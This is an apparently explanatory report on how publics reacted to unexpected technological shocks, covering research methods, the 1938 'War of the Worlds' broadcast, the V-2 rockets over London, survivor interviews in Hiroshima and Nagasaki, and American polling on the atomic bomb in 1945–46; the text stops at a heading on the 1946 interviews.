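# How publics have reacted to sudden technological events they did not expect

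## What an unwarned shock is and how reactions are measured

An *unwarned shock* is a technological event that most of the public did not expect. Early examples include the German V-2 rockets that began to fall on London in 1944, the two atomic bombs the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Later ones include the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the announcement of the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a series of incidents with AI systems in 2026. Pollsters, historians and disaster researchers have extensively documented how people reacted to such events, and their findings often differ from popular memory, in which the public tends to panic.

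### Four kinds of missing warning

Governments may keep a technology secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Very few people outside the project knew the bomb existed until President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima.

A technological event can also surprise the public after its developer has announced it, because hardly anyone noticed the announcement. Soviet scientists had said openly that they planned to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research in 1957 and 1958, but Sputnik still surprised most of the public.

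Only specialists had expected something like ChatGPT. Researchers had worked for years with large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, before OpenAI put one on the web for anyone to try. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the public had heard about the danger mainly through assurances from the nuclear industry and its regulators that a serious reactor accident was extremely unlikely.

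The kinds overlap, since some physicists had discussed atomic explosives in print before wartime secrecy began. But they differ in what an ordinary person could have known beforehand and whom that person could fairly blame afterwards. Newspaper readers could not have prepared for Hiroshima, whereas people living near Three Mile Island could compare official statements with what happened, which gave them reason to doubt later statements.

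### Panic, denial and adaptation

In everyday speech, panic means extreme fear, usually without good cause. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes this from a meaning common among disaster researchers, who use the word for flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. Because behaviour is easier to check than feeling, this report uses *panic* to mean flight or other action driven by fear that ignores other people and makes the person's own situation worse. By this definition, someone who lies awake over the news is afraid but has not panicked.

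Judging whether a reaction made things worse requires care, because an observer often learns only afterwards which exit was blocked. Researchers who interview survivors of fires and disasters object to the word "irrational" because the behaviour usually made sense given what the person knew at the time. They also find that panic depends on hope of escape, so people trapped in a sunken submarine, who see no way out, do not stampede.

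Panic of this kind is rare. Quarantelli cites studies by the sociologist Norris Johnson of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. In both, most people cooperated with those around them. Mawson (2005) likewise describes mass panic as uncommon in combat, air raids, fires and disasters, and mutual aid as more usual. *The First 72 Hours*, a handbook on disasters, treats the expectation of panic as a misconception, but allows that long-running technological disasters involving hazardous substances may be an exception to this solidarity and weaken a community's unity. This evidence comes mostly from people in immediate physical danger, whereas an unwarned shock reaches most people as news, at a distance, and they may have nothing to flee.

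Precautionary flight looks the same as panic in a traffic count. A family that hears of a leak at a nearby plant, picks up a grandmother and drives to relatives for the weekend may be badly frightened, but they have looked after one another and lowered their risk with modest inconvenience. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out how people left and what they knew.

A *moral panic* is a burst of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, that casts something as a danger to society. It can happen without anyone fleeing. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, list five features from the literature: concern rises, hostility grows toward the supposed cause, people broadly agree on the nature of the threat, they exaggerate its size, and the panic erupts and passes fairly quickly. Exaggeration is the hardest of these to establish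 for a new technology because it requires an independent estimate of the danger, and in the first months there may be none that experts accept.

*Denial* covers three responses: not believing that the event happened, accepting that it happened but playing down its meaning, and accepting the danger but not thinking about it (avoidance). Each needs its own survey question. Avoidance is the hardest to detect, because people who have put a danger out of mind and people who never thought it serious can both truthfully say that they seldom worry.

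*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of people holding on to a belief against the facts, is also unreliable. In it, Leon Festinger and two other psychologists reported that a small group became more committed after the catastrophe it expected did not happen. Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that members quickly gave up their beliefs and that the researchers had covertly manipulated the group.

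*Adaptation* is a lasting change in knowledge, behaviour or institutions that takes the new technology into account. A rush to buy books about rockets is adaptation only if some of its effects remain years later, so a survey in the week of the event cannot detect adaptation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A one-off poll records how the people a pollster could reach answered a particular question on certain dates. It cannot show that the event changed their opinions without an earlier poll for comparison, and pollsters rarely have one for a surprise. Even a survey team already at work in August 1945 had to improvise. The sociologist C. Wright Mills was studying opinion in Decatur, Illinois, that month, and Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?* describes him frantically writing and revising questions as the atomic bombs fell and Japan surrendered.

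In repeated polls, pollsters ask a new sample of people the same question each time. The results show only net change, so they can miss large shifts that offset each other. If 15 percent of people become more worried and 15 percent less worried, the total does not change.

A panel re-interviews the same people, so researchers can see who changed and in which direction. But participants drop out, often the less interested ones, and repeated questions about a subject may lead people to pay more attention to it. Dubèl and colleagues combined a panel with a study of the press. They surveyed a Dutch sample several times in 2023, scored 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT for tone, and linked the articles to the outlets each participant used. This design lets researchers test whether people who met more negative coverage became more negative themselves, which they couldn't do with only a poll or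 only the articles.

Records of behaviour, such as telephone traffic, hospital admissions or sales, do not depend on memory or on what people are willing to tell an interviewer, but they seldom reveal motives. Press and social media content is rich in reasons and feelings, though only those of the people who chose to write.

Averages from such material can shift even when nobody has changed their mind. In an invented case, people who post about a new chatbot rate it from 0 to 10. Every enthusiast gives it 8 and every sceptic gives it 3, both in the first week and two months later.

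| | Rating | Posting in week 1 | Posting in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 8 | 800 | 300 |
| Sceptics | 3 | 200 | 700 |
| Average rating | | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The average falls by 2.5 points because 500 enthusiasts lost interest in posting and 500 sceptics joined in. A headline writer would wrongly report that the public had come to like the chatbot less. This is a *composition effect*, a change in average opinion that comes from different people speaking or being counted. Researchers found one in real tweets about ChatGPT. Polls can show the same effect if a firm switches from telephone to online interviews, or if worried people become more willing to answer. A panel guards against it if the analyst compares only people who took part in both rounds.

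### The 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast

On 30 October 1938 the American radio network CBS broadcast an adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. Its director, Orson Welles, presented much of the story as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The invasion was fictional, so this was not strictly an unwarned shock, but the broadcast became the textbook example of a public that panics at sudden news.

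Some listeners did take the play for news. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz explains that late rewrites had pushed back the station break, so anyone who missed the opening waited almost 40 minutes to hear that the programme was fiction. Anxious people rang the police, newspapers and radio stations, and the calls convinced many journalists that the whole country was hysterical. The next morning's New York Times story, reprinted in The Old Radio Times (2013), began with "a wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners.

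The calls are weak evidence of panic. The journalism scholar W. Joseph Campbell told Nisbet, in *Halloween's Media Myth*, that many callers wanted to confirm what they had heard. Some called to compliment CBS. Campbell also describes people who had half understood the play and burst into churches and taverns to warn others, so part of the alarm came from neighbours rather than the radio. Schwartz told Princeton University (2018) that the cars in the famous traffic jam near the supposed landing site probably belonged to sightseers who had heard about a meteor.

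The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril later set out to explain why so many people had panicked, in *The Invasion from Mars* (Cantril, 1940). Time's review of the book, *Radio*, reports his estimates that 6 million people heard the broadcast, 1.7 million of them believed it was news, and 1.2 million were frightened. By those figures, 28 percent of the audience believed it and 20 percent were frightened.

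Cantril's two main sources were detailed interviews and a national poll. His team interviewed 135 people, and according to *“Jitterbugs” and “Crack-pots”* (Potter, 2003), the researchers already knew that the play had upset 100 of them. Such interviews can show how frightened listeners reasoned, but not how many listeners were frightened. For that, Cantril relied heavily on the poll, which was conducted by George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion.

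The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow criticized the estimate in Slate (2013). The institute polled people six weeks after the broadcast, when they had already read about the panic, and its audience figure was more than double any other measure, as Cantril admitted. He defended the figure by saying that the poll reached small communities and homes without telephones, which the radio ratings missed. His point about coverage is fair, but it does not address the effect of six weeks of publicity. Pooley and Socolow also objected that Cantril counted people whom the play had "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", since a good thriller has these effects even on listeners who know it is fiction.

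A telephone survey from the night of the broadcast suggests that the audience was small. The C. E. Hooper ratings service called 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2 percent, or about 100 households, named the Welles play or something like it, and none said a news broadcast. Cantril's figure of 28 percent is hard to reconcile with these answers. If that share of listeners had believed the play when the telephone rang, about two dozen of the 100 households should have mentioned news. The comparison is rough, since some of the calls may have come before the Martians appeared in the play.

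CBS ran its own survey. Frank Stanton, then a CBS researcher, recalls in an oral history (Columbia University Libraries, *Frank Stanton*, 2006) that he drafted the questionnaire that same night and had interviewers at work the next day. He suspected that people would accuse CBS of stirring up the population. He later said that most people had not heard the show and that those who had took it as a prank. Stanton's survey was better timed, but he also had an interest in protecting CBS.

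There is even less evidence of what people did. Cantril's colleagues checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock and found it false, and six New York hospitals had no record of any case caused by the broadcast. Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters about the programme. *Fake News and False Memories*, Socolow's review of Schwartz's book in *Reason*, reports that six letter writers described fleeing their homes and at least thirteen more had been ready to. Drawing on this and similar work, *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) concludes that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans fled outside. That number is a judgement and is not based on a sample. Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015) that the headlines prompted many people to write, and someone who had run into the street might well have preferred to keep quiet.

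The mail also shows that the measured reaction depends on whose letters are counted. By Potter's counts, 61 percent of the letters to the main CBS station and 91 percent of those to Welles's company were complimentary, but only about 40 percent of those to the Federal Communications Commission, the government regulator, supported the broadcast. Anyone who read only one of these sets of letters would have been confident but wrong about what the public thought.

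Reviews soon described the listeners Cantril had called "frightened" in stronger terms. Time's review reported that 1.2 million listeners "ran for the exits", watched the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. It also reported that the play had scared 80 percent of those who heard it in the South and 72 percent in much of the Midwest. These percentages do not fit a national figure of 20 percent and probably refer only to people who had taken the play for news. George Orwell's review, which The Orwell Society has republished, told British readers that the panic had affected well over a million people.

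Scholars still disagree about why newspapers pushed the story of the *War of the Worlds* panic so hard. Pooley and Socolow blame commercial rivalry, since radio had taken advertising from the press during the Depression. The Daily Beast's *The ‘War of the Worlds’ Panic Is a Myth* (2015) notes that Schwartz doubts this because newspaper circulation rose along with radio's popularity. Sociologists began to question the panic's scale in the 1980s, according to Center for Inquiry (1998), but the story has stayed in textbooks.

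A prompt, systematic survey can correct media reports of panic, as a Swedish case shows. A radio station there broadcast a fictional news report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, with radioactive clouds drifting over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later reported that people had fled. The sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed the population and, according to Quarantelli's summary, found that fewer than 10 percent of the audience had believed the programme at all, fewer than 1 percent had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

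## People attacked with unknown weapons: London, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1944–45

Londoners in September 1944 and the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were attacked with weapons they had never experienced. They were in real danger, unlike the listeners who believed the Martian play or the Barsebäck broadcast. If surprise attacks with unknown weapons cause mass panic, they should have caused it in these three cities.

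### Official silence about the V-2

The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile used in combat. It flew faster than sound, so it exploded before anyone could hear it coming, and the authorities could give no useful warning. The first to hit London killed three people in Chiswick, in the west of the city, on the evening of 8 September 1944. Hall (2021), in *‘Flying Gas Mains’*, puts the death toll in Britain at 2,855, from 1,115 rockets over seven months.

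The public had heard of a possible rocket. Prime Minister Winston Churchill mentioned it in Parliament in February 1944, and newspapers speculated freely, one about a bomb that froze everything within 200 yards. But in a Gallup poll of November 1943, 59 percent of respondents thought German talk of a secret weapon was a bluff and 21 percent believed it. The V-1, a pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosive, began to hit London in June 1944. By September the Allies had captured many of its launch sites. On 7 September, the day before the Chiswick rocket fell, Duncan Sandys, the member of Parliament who chaired the government's committee on the new weapons, told the press that the Battle of London was over "except possibly for a few last shots".

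Officials had planned for far worse. They feared 100,000 deaths in a single month. They intended to keep the press silent for 48 hours after the first rocket, but the silence lasted two months. Ministers worried that reports of where rockets fell would help the Germans correct their aim, and that any announcement would give them a propaganda success. Fear of panic had also influenced the planning. In 1943 the Ministry of Information argued that frequent newspaper articles about rockets might "add to the danger of panic" if an attack came. A committee under the civil servant Findlater Stewart at first took the opposite view, that an attack would shock people more if they did not expect it, but by July 1944 he too opposed an announcement.

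Londoners worked out what was happening despite the secrecy. In Whitehall, the Air Ministry scientist R. V. Jones and a colleague recognised the first rocket at once by its double bang, according to *V-2* (Millard, 2014). The public took a few days longer. On the morning after the Chiswick explosion, an official report on London opinion noted strong rumours of a rocket, along with talk of a thunderbolt, gunfire and an exploding gas main. By 13 September the prevailing idea was that the V-2 had arrived. Londoners mocked the official silence by calling each new bang another "flying gas main".

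Some later writers imply that the gas main explanation was a government cover story. In a passage quoted in Brentford and Chiswick Local History Society's *The Chiswick V2*, Roy Jenkins wrote that a gas main "was alleged" to have exploded, without saying who alleged it. Hall traces the explanation to public rumour, and the government records he cites show ministers withholding information rather than spreading a false account.

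People guessed correctly that the weapons were rockets but were often wrong about their power. According to rumour, some craters were larger than the Houses of Parliament and a single explosion had killed 5,000 people. Some said the rockets were full of ice or acid, or that the British government was firing them itself to stop evacuees from coming home.

On 12 September most Londoners whose views reached the Ministry of Home Security wanted an official statement. Three days later most reportedly accepted the need for silence. Outside London, opinion was about evenly divided by the end of the month. The home secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the War Cabinet that the public now favoured keeping the ban, which matched the London reports better than the national ones. The quoted reports refer to a "majority" and a "considerable minority" without giving counts, so the rapid swing in London may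 partly reflect officials hearing from different people.

### Morale under the rockets

On 8 November the German High Command announced that it was attacking London with the V-2, and two days later Churchill (1944) confirmed it in the House of Commons. He said that an earlier announcement might have given the enemy useful information, that casualties had so far not been heavy, and that the rocket's speed made reliable public warning impossible. Most people received the statement well, though some complained that it was overdue. It shocked those who had not heard the rumours. In Northern Ireland, far beyond the rockets' range, officials reported that it "came near to unsteadying the public".

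Newspapers still could not print where the rockets had landed or how many people they had killed. This angered people in the East End of London and in Essex, where many of the rockets fell. Some wanted the rest of the country to know what London was suffering, and others worried that the government would not pay pensions or compensation for deaths and damage it would not attribute to the enemy. Hall concludes that the public tolerated complete silence better than partial silence. But his source for both complaints is a weekly Ministry of Information report issued the day before Churchill spoke, so the resentment had begun while the silence was still complete.

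The Ministry of Information's secret weekly summaries of public feeling suggest that the rockets were only one of several things lowering people's spirits. In the week before the first V-2, the ministry's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report* (1944) described spirits as "still soaring" because of Allied advances in Europe. By mid-October it was reporting a further drop, as people resigned themselves to another winter of war. Soon after Churchill's statement it found little change, and a week later it described people as depressed by bad weather and rockets. In late December it attributed a further fall mainly to the German offensive in the west and the situation in Greece.

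In November the Ministry of Home Security also assessed morale in 475 extracts from letters and telegrams. It judged morale to be good in 74 percent, bad in 22 percent and neither in 4 percent. Hall warns that the extracts were not a representative sample and that nobody knows how officials decided what counted as good. In an opinion poll with broadly similar results, 61 percent claimed that the rockets did not affect them.

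Mass-Observation, a research organisation that recorded everyday talk and behaviour, interviewed people about the rockets. One man said that worrying was pointless because a rocket would either have his "ticket" on it or not. A woman found it awful never to know whether she would be alive the next moment. People were about equally divided over the lack of warning. Some were glad that "it's all over before you know about it", while others thought the government should do something.

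More people began sleeping in shelters again, and sightseers went to look at the damage. Workers at an aircraft factory became anxious to go home and check on their families after an explosion, and officials at the Ministry of Aircraft Production wondered whether agitators were trying to slow production. Evacuees kept coming back to London, at a rate of 10,000 a week by January 1945. Many people were badly frightened, but the evacuees' return suggests there was no mass panic.

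### The first hours in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Before August 1945 the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki felt fairly safe from heavy bombing. They gave several explanations for this in interviews for *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), a study by the US government's Strategic Bombing Survey. Some residents believed that the Americans were sparing the cities because many Christians lived there. One rumour was that President Truman's mother was in Hiroshima. A more worrying theory was that the Americans were saving the cities for "something big".

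The bomb exploded in Hiroshima on 6 August, 45 minutes after the all-clear, when few people paid attention to a small group of planes. In Nagasaki three days later, the air-raid alarm sounded seven minutes after the explosion. Only about 400 people were in the city's tunnels, which had room for about 30 percent of the population.

Many survivors in Nagasaki first thought that an ordinary bomb had fallen directly on them. Even people at the outer edge of the blast reported a direct hit, according to the prefecture's account in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a Survey report republished by Atomic Archive. Until then, damage of that kind had always meant that a bomb had landed close by. Military experts in Tokyo reasoned similarly. Hisatsune Sakomizu, the chief cabinet secretary, told the Survey that they first suggested a four-ton bomb had burst in the air, then calculated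 that this was too small and suggested 100 tons.

Survivors were unprepared for radiation sickness. People who had seemed to escape harm lost their hair and died days or weeks later. One man told the Survey's interviewers about a neighbour who came home and died after a week, and said a death in the bombing itself would have been easier to bear.

Much of Hiroshima's population fled the city to escape the fires and find food and shelter. Within 24 hours thousands were returning to look for relatives and see what remained of their property, and the authorities had to block the roads. On 7 August, 190 policemen and more than 2,000 members of the civil defence corps reported for duty, although both forces had suffered heavy casualties.

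Other accounts describe less orderly behaviour. A Nagasaki survivor said she became hysterical when she saw her bleeding grandmother and ran around without knowing what to do. Father Siemes, a German Jesuit in the Hiroshima area, described many uninjured people rushing past the wounded, "concerned only with the welfare of their own families", and nobody thinking of organising help. He and his companions did use a cart to take some of the injured to a dressing station. His description is the best evidence of people ignoring others in need, but those people were searching for or protecting their families in a city with few working doctors. Leaving a burning city was also sensible. Neither putting family first nor leaving counts as panic, because neither clearly left people worse off.

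### The Strategic Bombing Survey's interviews

The Survey's Morale Division interviewed about 3,150 Japanese civilians between 10 November and 29 December 1945. It chose them from local ration board lists. The interviewers were Americans of Japanese ancestry. The sample covered people aged 16 to 70 but left out anyone who had served in the armed forces during the war, was in an institution or was extremely ill. It also left out Hokkaido, Shikoku and south-eastern Kyushu. It included 128 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and 120 in the surrounding areas. Of these 248 people, 70 percent said they had experienced an atomic bomb directly.

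Interviewers asked everyone the same main questions, including "What did you think of the atomic bomb?" Between half and two-thirds of those in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki areas described fear or terror, which often lasted well beyond the day of the bombing. People ran for shelter whenever they saw a plane, so often that some had no time to eat. About a quarter expressed admiration for the bomb's power or the science behind it, and 19 percent expressed anger or hatred toward the Americans. In Japan as a whole, 57 percent reported fear, though it was less intense than in the two bombed areas. About a fifth expressed admiration and 12 percent anger.

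The Survey measured morale separately from fear, because a frightened person may still be willing to fight. It asked people whether and when they had begun to doubt victory, when they had become certain that Japan could not win, and whether they had ever felt unable to go on with the war. The answers suggest that before 1 July 1945, morale was higher in the two target areas than elsewhere.

| Before 1 July 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki areas | Urban Japan | Rural Japan |
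|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted that Japan would win | 59% | 74% | 75% |
| Certain that Japan could not win | 31% | 47% | 48% |
| Unwilling to go on with the war | 12% | 34% | 33% |

In the target areas of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 28 percent said the atomic bomb had made them certain that Japan could not win, and 24 percent said it had made them unwilling to continue the war. In Japan as a whole, 10 percent gave each answer. But morale in the target areas had started higher, so by the end of the war it was no lower than in the rest of the country, where people had endured months of ordinary bombing, hunger and defeats.

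The differences in the table are too large to dismiss as chance, even though a sample of 248 has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points. Memory is a bigger problem, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey itself suggested that the atomic bomb may have made the months before it seem easy by comparison. Another reason for caution is that the Survey estimated from the interviews that bombing had killed about 900,000 people in Japan, but its figure from official Japanese sources was about 330,000.

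The interviewers also represented the country that had dropped the bombs, where most people approved of their use. Some respondents hoped the Americans would give them food. The Survey accepted that it had probably underestimated anger because respondents were afraid or polite. It also thought some of the restraint was genuine, because many people blamed their own government or saw the bombing as an unavoidable part of war.

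### What Japanese people could learn about the bomb

The Japanese government heard very early that the weapon might be atomic. Sakomizu recalled that the Domei news agency telephoned him at about two in the morning on 7 August with Truman's announcement. Yet the official statement that Japanese newspapers printed on 8 August referred only to a "new-type bomb" (*shingata bakudan*) and said that an investigation was under way. A reader in Nagasaki could learn that something unusual had happened in Hiroshima, but not that one bomb had destroyed most of the city or that it gave off dangerous radiation. In Hiroshima, the authorities brought in 210,000 newspapers a day from other towns to stop rumours and steady morale, but these papers contained little about the weapon.

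American censorship replaced Japan's wartime controls. In September 1945 the occupation authorities issued a press code that forbade anything likely to disturb public tranquillity. They censored Japanese publications until 1949 and held back many accounts of what the bombs had done to people. Survivors with unexplained illnesses therefore had little chance to read about others like themselves, and people elsewhere in Japan learned about the bomb mostly from controlled reports. By the time of the Survey's interviews, only 1 percent of people in cities and 2 percent in rural areas had not heard of the bomb, but those who had heard of it did not necessarily know what it did.

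Poor access to news may help explain why the bomb affected morale so unevenly. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 25 percent said it had made them certain of defeat. Elsewhere the share fell with distance, from 23 percent in the nearest group of cities to 6 percent in the farthest. The Survey thought the effect would have been greater if news had spread as freely as it did in the United States. It also pointed out that people far away had already lost hope for other reasons, or had troubles of their own. The figures cannot separate these explanations, because people farther from the two cities had both less information and less contact with the victims.

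### The evidence on mass panic

The psychologist Irving Janis reviewed reactions to air attack for the RAND Corporation in *Air war and emotional stress* (1951). *Human Factors in Tactical Nuclear Combat* (Vineberg, 1965) summarises his main conclusions on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Acute fear was the usual first response, and the sight of so many burned and maimed people caused much of the lasting distress. A few terrified survivors briefly acted impulsively or in a disorganised way, but Janis found little sign of mass panic or widespread antisocial behaviour. Emotional reactions to the atomic explosions resembled those to severe conventional raids on Britain, Germany and Japan.

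The Survey's summary seems to contradict Janis, since it describes "indescribable terror and panic" after the explosions. But its detailed chapter on the atomic bombs reports how frightened people were, not how they behaved. Janis relied heavily on the same interviews, along with the survivors' stories in John Hersey's book *Hiroshima*, so his conclusion is a more careful reading of largely the same evidence and not independent confirmation.

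Ordinary bombing also caused people to flee. More than 8.5 million left Japanese cities during the war, many of them after the fire raids on Tokyo in March 1945. By then incendiary bombs were familiar, and people left because they knew what the bombs could do.

Personal experience of danger seems to affect people's fear more than a weapon's novelty does. Janis used a distinction between a "near miss", in which someone narrowly escapes death, sees others die close by or loses a loved one, and a "remote miss", in which the alarm sounds but the bombs fall elsewhere. People tend to become less afraid after several remote misses, whereas near misses sustain their fear. Near misses were extremely common in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would explain why people there kept running for shelter at the sight of a plane. The distinction also fits London, where officials described people who lived close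 to the explosions as "nervy", while many others said the rockets did not affect them.

This evidence cannot rule out panic among those who died. The bomb killed about 30 percent of the people in Hiroshima, and the interviews, held three months later, could not include anyone who had run the wrong way and burned to death. The Survey also left out the extremely ill, who must have included some of the worst injured. People who had abandoned a relative or a neighbour had good reason not to tell anyone, especially an officer of the occupying power. Still, most survivors did not describe such behaviour, and people came back to the city within a day to search for their families.

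Reactions in the three cities are also a poor guide to how a population at peace would react. Vineberg cautioned that the Japanese had been at war for some time and had no preconceptions about nuclear weapons, while later populations would have many. Londoners had lived through the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41, and already knew how to shelter, evacuate and carry on working.

Even less is known about the long-term psychological effects on atomic-bomb survivors. Janis concluded that air attacks had caused only a slight increase in chronic mental disorders, but few researchers followed these survivors over time. According to *Psychological Effects*, a page by RERF, the foundation that studies the survivors' health, psychiatrists in both cities reported more complaints of fatigue, memory loss and other neurotic symptoms in the 1950s, but could not easily tell whether the causes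 were psychological or due to radiation. The historian Ran Zwigenberg, in *Kubo Yoshitoshi and the psychology of war and peace* (2023), treats the Survey's 1945 interviews with Hiroshima survivors as the start of worldwide efforts to study the psychological effects of the nuclear age. But according to *Nuclear Minds*, the first large study of survivors' psychology, by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, did not come until the 1960s.

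## How Americans took the news of the atomic bomb, 1945–47

Americans learned about the atomic bomb from the government that built it. They were thousands of miles from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no enemy could yet attack them with such a bomb. Their reactions therefore show how people deal with a terrible danger that is real but distant. Pollsters questioned them many times over the next two years, and in 1946 a team of social scientists asked them at length why they did or did not worry about the bomb.

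### What people could have known

Scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and for a couple of years American newspapers and magazines wrote freely about what might follow. *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War* (Farrell, 1995) counts more than 100 scientific papers on nuclear fission in 1939 alone. In July 1940 *Collier's* magazine ran an article by the physicist R. M. Langer, who promised atomic power so cheap that class distinctions and war would disappear. William Laurence, a science reporter at the New York Times, wrote about fission often. *The improbable William Laurence* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes how he revived images from the days of radium, such as a thimble of water with enough energy to move a ship across the ocean.

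A keen magazine reader could have known that atomic energy was possible, and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into fiction in 1914. But the American project stayed secret, apart from a few leaks. In one of the worst, a Cleveland journalist learned in 1943 of a secret laboratory in the desert. Farrell argues that Americans had no opinion about the bomb before August 1945 because they had no information about it. Even Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it when he became president in April 1945, and he waited 13 days for a full briefing.

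### The announcement

The White House released the news at 11 a.m. Eastern time on 6 August, while Truman was sailing home from the Potsdam conference. His acting press secretary, Eben Ayers, told reporters that he had "a darn good story" and handed out a 1,160-word statement. Officials had drafted it before Truman left for Potsdam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”* (2006). A surviving draft, *President Truman's Press Conference Speech* (Truman, 1945), has a blank for the city's name. Arthur W. Page, an AT&T vice-president and a founder of corporate public relations, wrote the statement.

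In *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima* (Truman, 1945), Truman compared the bomb with 20,000 tons of TNT, presented it as repayment for Pearl Harbor and threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". He spent much of the rest praising the project, which had cost two billion dollars and employed 125,000 people at its peak. He also suggested that atomic energy might one day supplement coal and oil. In the best-known text of the statement, he called Hiroshima, where about 350,000 people lived, "an important Japanese Army base".

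The historian Paul Boyer wrote about these years in *By the bomb's early light* and again in the essays of *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998). He points out that Truman's statement did not mention radiation or the number of dead.

Reporters who wanted more detail could use stories the army had already prepared. In the spring of 1945 it had recruited Laurence, the only journalist it invited into the project. He first wrote a 17-page draft of the president's statement, but James Conant, the president of Harvard, called it "much too detailed, too phony", and nobody used it. Laurence also wrote dozens of news stories explaining roughly how the bomb worked and who had built it. Army lawyers toned them down, and the army gave them to newspapers without his name and encouraged editors to add their own bylines. People who read several newspapers that week might have thought that several reporters had investigated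 the story independently. Laurence said little about radiation. Wellerstein does not blame him, because the project's experts had told Laurence that the blast or heat would already have killed anyone close enough to suffer from it.

Farrell's main point is that the bomb was first presented to the public through familiar ideas about war, science and progress. This is *anchoring*, or understanding something new by placing it in a familiar category. A reader on 6 August could see the bomb as revenge for Pearl Harbor, or as one of the wonders of American industry, without having to think of it as unprecedented.

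### Approval and alarm

Others described the bomb in older and darker terms. On the evening of 6 August, the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told listeners that "we have created a Frankenstein". The St. Louis Post-Dispatch warned the next day that science might have left the earth to the ants, and on 8 August the Milwaukee Journal printed a map of Milwaukee overlaid with Hiroshima's circles of destruction. The North Carolina country singer Fred Kirby wrote a song about atomic power and divine judgment after a sleepless night. A woman in New York State who had just come home with a newborn son wrote that she had spent most of the week in or near tears.

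The historian Spencer Weart, who traces these images in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) and a later revision, says they came so quickly because people already had them. Fantasies of a ruined planet, a transforming ray and a shining city of the future were popular long before anyone had split an atom. In *Nuclear fear revisited*, Crease summarises the usual plot, in which an arrogant scientist pries into nature's secrets and releases a power he cannot control. Weart's account explains the images of Frankenstein and the ants better than knowledge of the bomb could, because almost nobody knew anything about the bomb on 6 August.

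Boyer concludes that for most Americans the news brought "not joy but profound apprehension". He relies mainly on editors, broadcasters, ministers and people who wrote letters, and he notes that more highly placed observers seemed more uneasy. The polls, which covered more ordinary people, showed a different mood.

Gallup asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" and 85 percent approved, 10 percent disapproved and 5 percent had no opinion. Gallup (2005) dates the interviews to 10–15 August, but another article by Gallup dates the survey to 24–29 August and suggests that news of Japan's surrender, which reached Americans on 14 August, helped produce the high figure. If the earlier dates are right, most people answered before they heard of the surrender, so it can explain little of their approval.

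*Fortune* magazine offered people more choices in a survey released on 30 November. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), which compiles the results, gives release dates rather than interview dates.

| What the United States should have done | Share |
|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs at all | 4.5% |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated region first, and one on a city only if Japan still did not surrender | 13.8% |
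| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

About 76 percent accepted the bombing of both cities or wanted more bombing, and 18 percent would have preferred a demonstration or no bomb. The first figure is lower than Gallup's 85 percent, but people may not have changed their minds, since some who said yes to Gallup would probably have picked a demonstration if Gallup had offered it.

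Wartime hatred explains part of the approval, and Boyer documents how racist some of it was. Many people also thought the bomb had saved them from a long war. In the same *Fortune* survey, 53 percent believed that Japan would have held out for at least six more months without it. In 1946, after the *Fortune* survey, the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb.

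In late August 1945 Gallup also asked whether the development of the bomb was good or bad, and 69 percent said good and 17 percent bad. Most people also thought the bomb was dangerous. In polling results that the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) released on 8 December, 83 percent saw "a very real danger" that atomic bombs would kill most of the city people on earth if another world war came, and 59 percent saw a very real danger of an atomic attack on the United States in the next 25 years. But when Gallup asked in October for the most important problem of the coming year, only 2 percent named control of the atomic bomb. Jobs came first with 42 percent, then strikes with 32.

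Two months after the war, Gallup asked whether the country could "develop a way to protect ourselves" if others used atomic bombs against it. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that 53 percent said yes, 22 percent said no and 25 percent had no opinion. Many people therefore saw a real danger, and either expected no defence or didn't know whether one was possible, but still put strikes and jobs first. These polls don't show how they managed to do so.

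### The 1946 interviews

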